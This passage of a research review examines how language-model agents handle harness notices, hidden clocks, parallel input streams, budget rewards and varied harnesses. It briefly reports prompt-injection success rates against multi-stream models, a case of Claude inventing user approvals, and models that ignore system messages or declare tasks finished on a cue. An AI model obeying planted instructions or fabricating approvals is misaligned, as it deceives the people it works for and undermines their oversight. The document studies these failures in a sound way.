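The model used the hidden number. When the number gave an incorrect time, the model usually chose the action that would have suited that time. It also followed the hidden number in 91% of cases where the text gave a different time. A hidden clock therefore needs to be at least as reliable as a written one, and neither the user nor anyone else reading the conversation would see its errors.

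Training mattered more than giving the model the time through a hidden channel. Writing the time in the text did not help the untrained model, but a model trained with written times did better than the hidden-channel model. The hidden-channel model also had trouble with unfamiliar problems. It scored 84% on new durations but only 51% when a quota was the only constraint, though quotas had appeared in training alongside other constraints.

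The tasks are artificial, and a simple program that applies the rules solves them all. *ChronoState* recommends such programs for simple time checks. A similar channel might carry a token count, but a single number can't represent why a test failed or which file has changed.

### One stream for each source

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, replace the single sequence with parallel streams, one each for the user, the system instructions, the model's reasoning and its reply. At every step, the model reads the next token from each input stream and predicts one token for each output stream. It does this in one forward pass, the calculation an ordinary model runs once to predict one token. A stream stays empty for any step in which it has no new content.

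In this invented example, a test result arrives while the model is already writing its reply.

| Step | Test status (input) | Reasoning (output) | Reply (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tests | checking | The |
| 2 | failed | results | fix |
| 3 | – | failure | is |
| 4 | – | revise | not |
| 5 | – | – | ready |

The word "not" at step 4 can depend on everything in the first three rows, including "failed." An ordinary model would finish its reply before the harness could deliver the result. Each prediction uses the earlier steps of every stream:

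P(next token in one stream | all earlier tokens in all streams)

Every stream counts its positions from zero, so tokens that arrive at the same time have the same position number. The model also adds a learned stream vector to each token vector, as Wu and colleagues do to mark sources. Tokens in the same row are not supposed to influence one another, but Su and colleagues relax this rule slightly during training so they can use standard fast software.

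Natural conversations in this format are scarce, so Su and colleagues made their own training data:

1. In one method, a language model rewrites existing examples so that the assistant starts replying after only a few of the user's words. It opens with a phrase such as "Let me start helping you" and continues using only what the user has said so far.
2. In another, a language model writes a whole conversation as a table, one row at a time, which keeps it from using later information.
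3. A judge model looks for replies that depend on words the user hasn't yet said, and the researchers discard those examples.
4. Further checks remove examples that are repetitive, incomplete or inconsistent with a stream's role.
5. The new model then learns to predict the next token in each stream, much as in ordinary training.

The speed tests used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter model with a version trained on a single stream.

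| Test | Accuracy, one stream | Accuracy, parallel streams | Reduction in time | Reduction in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.4% | 88.9% | 28% | 35% |
| Harder mathematics | 60.8% | 64.0% | 42% | 46% |
| Logic | 62.0% | 63.6% | 19% | 36% |
| Questions about a text | 75.1% | 74.7% | 43% | 65% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the model could begin replying before the question ended. But the time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of tokens, so the model saved time by writing shorter answers rather than by writing faster.

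Another test shows the benefit of parallel work more clearly. Su and colleagues added a stream that checked the solution while the model was still writing it, and compared this with a model that solved the problem before checking its solution. On the logic test, both reached about 65% accuracy, but the parallel version took about 41% less time although it wrote only 11% fewer tokens.

Separate streams also made models less likely to follow instructions planted in data. In a test of such attacks, the success rate fell from 76% to 42% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 81% to 42% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Neither model had been trained against attacks, and their ability to follow instructions stayed about the same or improved. The remaining 42% success rate contradicts Su and colleagues' claim that user tokens "structurally cannot override system-level instructions". Although the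 streams have separate labels and positions, each can still influence the others. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the stream vectors rather than the parallel layout.

The main advantage for harness messages is that a status notice could arrive at any moment without interrupting the user's text or looking like part of it. None of the experiments includes a stream for such notices. A model would still have to learn when a notice should change its plan, and an agent that reacts to every update as it arrives might become easier to distract. In the earlier tests with subagents, agents did worse when results arrived while they were working.

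Extra reasoning streams might at least show how an agent interprets a notice. Su and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 3,864 artificial conversations with ten streams, eight of them for reasoning. In everyday scenarios, 44% of the time the model's reasoning contained a relevant concern that its answer left out, compared with 6% for the original model. A developer could check these streams for signs that a token count had made the agent hurry.

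### What a separate channel costs

Developers who use a model through a provider's API can't add any of these channels, because they can send only the messages the API accepts. The provider, or someone running an open model, has to train the new parts and change the software that serves the model. That software must carry a source label with every token, from the harness to the model's internal calculations. Parallel streams also need new rules for positions, attention and output. The attention gates would need further work on some newer models, because they don't directly fit designs that replace standard attention with a form that uses less compute.

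The ASIDE model's lower accuracy on prompts with worked examples suggests that retraining can damage what a model already does well. Keeping the model frozen reduces this risk, but the evidence still comes from open models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024. Su and colleagues describe their models as relatively small and their training data as tiny by current standards. Leading models have gone through several stages of training that reinforce the ordinary message format, so a provider might have to repeat much of that training with streams.

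To justify these costs, a separate channel should outperform ordinary text when the model is trained equally on both. The available comparisons disagree. In *ChronoState*, times written as text scored 99%, while the separate channel scored 93%. In Penman's tests against planted instructions, models trained to recognize special tokens or text markers separated instructions from data about as well as the model with hidden marks. They scored 68% to 80% for usefulness, compared with 93% for the hidden marks, but their training had also changed the model's weights, which may explain some of the gap.

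## Can training on mixed message streams make behavior steadier?

A provider can also keep the ordinary single sequence of tokens and train the model on sequences in which user messages, tool results, notices and interruptions arrive in varied order. The aim is to teach the model when a notice should change its next step. This kind of training has made models better at using budget notices, handling late results and working in unfamiliar harnesses. But most experiments use only notices that matter or only notices that don't, so they don't show whether a model can learn to tell the two apart.

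### An invented pair of examples

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a date bug and is about to run the tests. The harness adds a line saying that date.py has changed since the agent last read it. The agent should reread the file, because someone may have overwritten the fix. In the paired example, the line says that README.md has changed instead, and the agent should run the tests as planned. Apart from the filename, the two notices have the same wording, role and position, so the model can respond correctly to both only by considering how the changed file relates to the task.

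With just this pair, the model could still learn that notices about README.md never matter. Adding a second task prevents that:

| Task | Notice about date.py | Notice about README.md |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the date bug | Reread date.py | Run the tests |
| Correct the instructions in README.md | Continue editing | Reread README.md |

The position of the notice should vary too, or the model may learn to respond to where the notice appears instead of what it means, as some models did with system messages.

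One way to train on such examples is to have the model imitate the right next step. Training then adjusts the model to increase

*m*₁ log P(token 1) + *m*₂ log P(token 2) + …

where each probability depends on all the earlier tokens, and *m* is 1 for tokens the agent should write and 0 for everything else. The zeros keep the model from learning to write notices and user messages itself, which is one suspected cause of Claude's invented approvals. The other way is reinforcement learning.

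### Budget notices

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The main tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital chores by writing code that calls simulated apps. At every turn, the model's input included the total budget and how much was left. The budget limited steps, tool calls or tokens, and the researchers trained a separate model for each. They trained a second set of models to solve tasks in BabyAI, a text-based grid world, within a limited number of turns.

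The control model received the same notices, but its reward depended only on completing the task. It used roughly the same number of steps or tokens whatever the budget was, so seeing budget notices during training was not enough to teach it to use them. Agents whose reward also depended on the budget generally used more when they had more, and the better rewards raised the rate of success within budget. Three of the budget-trained versions also made more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps, averaging about 1.9 with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The control made about one call per step in both cases.

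The choice of reward affects whether an agent learns to give up. Gate, the simplest of the budget rewards, gives 1 for success within the budget and 0 for anything else. Gate-Neg gives −1 whenever the agent goes over. Dual uses the task result *R* (1 or 0), the cost *C* and the budget *B*:

return = *R* − ½ × (*C*/*B* − 1, limited to between 0 and 1) − *Λ* if *C* is greater than *B*

The penalty *Λ* for a given budget rises, up to ½, while the model exceeds that budget too often. With a budget of 10 steps, all three rewards give 1 to an agent that succeeds in 8 steps and 0 to one that gives up after 8. They differ when the agent takes 12 steps. The last column shows how many percentage points each reward's rate of success within budget fell below the best reward's, averaged over the budgets.

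| Reward | Succeeds in 12 steps | Fails after 12 steps | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Dual, at its highest price | 0.4 | −0.6 | 2.9 |

Under Gate-Neg, an agent that gives up after 8 steps scores higher than one that solves the task in 12. Models trained this way generally stayed within budget most often but solved fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made them hesitant near the limit. Such training could plausibly give a model context anxiety. Gate-Neg comes from the report on Kimi K3, which was one of the models that compacted very early when the harness gave no threshold, but the connection may be a coincidence.

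The learned behavior carried over to new budgets and tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model trained on six step budgets from 10 to 29, and the better versions kept their advantage in tests with budgets from 4 to 36. They also kept it on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps and, without retraining, on 3,116 scenarios from ASTRA, a test of personal assistants. ASTRA used the same coding interface, which made the transfer easier.

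Most of the comparisons between rewards are based on one training run each. The experiment also never removed the count of the remaining budget, so an agent with a step budget might have used only the total and counted its own steps.

*ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did test a version without budget notices. Its agent searches for answers to sets of questions, with room for only a few thousand tokens of context. Before each search result loads, the agent sees the result's length and how much room is left, then decides whether to summarize none, some or all of its earlier work. The reward is the accuracy of the answers, or zero if the context ever overflows.

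Removing the notices lowered this agent's scores considerably. Adding them to another search agent hardly helped, but that agent had no way to summarize, so it could do little in response. It is unclear from the description whether the version without notices had been trained with them. If it had, some of the drop could come from their sudden absence.

The trained agent also summarized more often when it needed to. The 7-billion-parameter version summarized 1.1 times on average with 2 questions per task and 2.7 times with 32. MEM1, an earlier agent that summarizes without considering its budget, summarized less often with more questions, dropping from 1.9 times to 1.3.

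In *ContextBudget*, training with a limit that switched at random between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens gave the worst results, and gradually tightening the limit from 8,000 to 4,000 gave the best. On tasks with 16 questions, the tightening schedule scored 4.0 out of 16, compared with 1.4 for a constant limit of 8,000. Lamb and colleagues also drew their budgets at random, but with success. This may have worked because they based the budgets on what a trained agent normally used, so many runs could succeed from the start.

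### Results that arrive while the model is writing

Most agents wait for a tool to finish before they continue, but an asynchronous agent keeps working, and the result interrupts whatever it is writing. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train two small models to work this way. Their training software measures time in tokens. If a search takes one second and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the result interrupts the model after 50 tokens. The user's request also arrives a few words at a time, as it would in speech. Some training examples include a tool call made too early and then corrected once the user has said more.

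The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several searches, and TinyAgent, a set of assistant tasks on a laptop.

| Training and test | Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B, TinyAgent | Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-3B, TinyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ordinary test | 68.6% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary training, asynchronous test | 33.4% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 10.8% |
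| Asynchronous training, asynchronous test | 67.5% | 62.1% | 68.7% | 65.2% |

Models trained on messages in a fixed order did very badly when the order changed, and training on the new order recovered nearly all of the loss. The asynchronous version also has its own tags and a new pause action, so unfamiliar syntax may have caused part of the drop. With only a few examples in its prompt, a stronger commercial model from OpenAI lost less than 2 points on either test.

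*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) argues that such training is unnecessary. In its simplest test, recent Qwen models were able to use a missing detail or correction that arrived while they were working on a problem. But a correction from the user nearly always matters, so this doesn't test whether a model can ignore an irrelevant update. Delays are harder to handle when an agent has several tasks at once. In *AsyncTool* (2026), which delays tool results while the agent works on multiple tasks, GPT-5 scored 92% for choosing the right functions but only 31% overall.

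*Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closer to testing both kinds of update. Its voice agent, based on Qwen3-8B, starts work while the user is still talking. The harness closes the model's current reasoning, inserts the user's latest words as an ordinary chat message and lets the model continue. The agent can look up the weather in Denver as soon as the user mentions it, but should wait for the last number if the user is dictating a sum. Li and Shi added more training examples like the sum to teach the model when not to act early. The two cases resemble the pair of file notices, except that the messages contain the user's words.

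Over all training stages, the share of tasks completed rose from 48% to an average of 73% across repeated runs of the final stage. When the reward covered correctness but not timing, early lookups fell from 100% to 21% of the cases where they were possible, although accuracy was unaffected. The figure rose to 61% after Li and Shi added timing to the reward. A harness developer who measured only task success could miss a similar decline in a model's response to notices.

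Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* (May 2026) describes a model the company trained from scratch for live conversation. The model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, all in a single token sequence. Su and colleagues trained their parallel streams to handle interruptions too. In *Interaction Models*, a second model works on longer jobs in the background, and the first brings up the results when they fit the conversation instead of as soon as they arrive.

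One of the company's tests, FD-bench v1.5, includes interruptions by the user, short acknowledgments such as "mm-hm", remarks to other people and background speech. Only the interruptions should usually change what the model does. The company's model scored 77.8, and the best model from another company scored 54.3. The models differ in much more than how they learned to handle interruptions. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the company's model is better both at reacting to interruptions and at carrying on through the rest.

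### One harness or several

The best evidence about harmless harness text comes from Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They made three versions of each of five parts of a harness:

- The system prompt gives its rules directly, within a description of a product, or within a story.
- The tools have their original names, similar names or meaningless ones, and the last two versions add tools that do nothing.
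- Tool results arrive alone, with details of the computers that ran them, or inside tags with details such as the exit code and running time.
- The harness keeps the whole conversation or compacts it in one of two ways.
- The agent works freely, must plan first, or must plan and then check its progress every three steps.

These make 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained in 18 of them, chosen so that each pair of versions from different parts appeared together in exactly two. They tested in 18 others and in Claude Code. The table shows a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores on one set of office-style tasks.

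| Training | Original harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The first model scored almost 12 points lower outside the original harness, while the second scored only 1 point lower. Variety in training therefore made the model much less sensitive to harness changes that left the task the same. However, the unseen harnesses were new combinations of familiar parts, so its training had already included every kind of wording in them. The advantage in Claude Code was smaller, at 3.6 points.

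The parts also changed together, so the scores don't isolate the effect of extra text around tool results. In another model's ratings of their work, the agents improved less at reading tool results than at tracking progress, following procedures and recovering from errors.

Some of the benefit may come from the messiness of the training harnesses rather than their variety. Bai and colleagues also trained a smaller model in a single harness with useless tools, extra text, compaction and progress checks. Over three sets of tasks in Claude Code, it averaged 36.1, compared with 28.6 for the same model trained in the clean original harness and 37.2 for the one trained in 18 harnesses. Variety had a clearer advantage in the 18 unseen combinations, where the model trained in the messy harness averaged 35.8 and the one trained in 18 harnesses averaged 40.9. More variety was not always better, since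 training in all 243 harnesses for the same number of steps gave worse results than training in the chosen 18.

Skills also transferred in other studies, but those studies had weaker controls. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training only in a harness called ZeroClaw raised a model's score there by 13.5 points and its scores in two unseen harnesses, OpenClaw and Codex, by 3.3 and 4.6. Training in all three raised the OpenClaw and Codex scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points, but the model had then trained in those harnesses. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, training in four small harnesses was accompanied by a rise from about 50% to 66% on software tasks in three others, including Codex and Claude Code. The report has no comparison model trained in a single harness, so it is unclear how much the variety of harnesses contributed. *Harness-S* (2026) found that mixing harnesses alone worked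 less well than a method that learns from cases where a related harness succeeds and the original fails. Even that method scored lower in outside harnesses than in its own.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest example of training on reminders themselves. The training data included 1.3 billion tokens of agent runs from several harnesses, and the developers deliberately kept the harnesses' reminders and compaction. The report says this variety improved generalization in internal evaluations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reminders.

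### Steadiness and responsiveness

Researchers have tested two of the main claims on harmless harness text: that models can learn to follow budget notices, and that varied training makes them less sensitive to irrelevant differences. The claim that one model can learn to do both, and sort new kinds of notice correctly, is an inference from these results and from the work on speech.

The two kinds of training could teach opposite habits. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the budget notice always mattered, so a model might learn to react to any count the harness shows. In Bai and colleagues' harnesses, the text around a tool result didn't change the information the task needed, so a model could safely learn to skip it. But one version of that text included an exit code, which may be the only sign of failure if a later command fails without printing an error. A model that has learned to skip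 the code will carry on as if the command had worked. A similar failure seems to have happened already with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which can ignore real system messages after tool results.

Measuring this risk takes two rates:

responsiveness = P(next step changes | the notice matters)

steadiness = P(next step stays the same | the notice doesn't matter)

A single accuracy score can hide a failure in either steadiness or responsiveness. If one notice in 100 matters, a model that ignores them all makes the right choice 99% of the time and is perfectly steady but completely unresponsive. A developer can include more of the important notices in training and report steadiness and responsiveness separately. The balance should also depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Rereading a file unnecessarily takes a few seconds, while missing a notice that a colleague has edited it could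 destroy the colleague's work.

The second risk is that the model comes to depend on a single harness. For example, if a harness always sends the same reminder just before a task ends, the model may learn to finish when it sees the reminder, whether or not the work is done. A company that sells a model and a harness together may accept some dependence, since training in 18 harnesses brought no gain in the original one. But its users would still face this risk whenever the harness changed, and Qwen Code went through 35 releases in the study described earlier. Developers could check for this dependence by rewording or moving the notices without changing their meaning, then seeing whether the model still takes the same next step.
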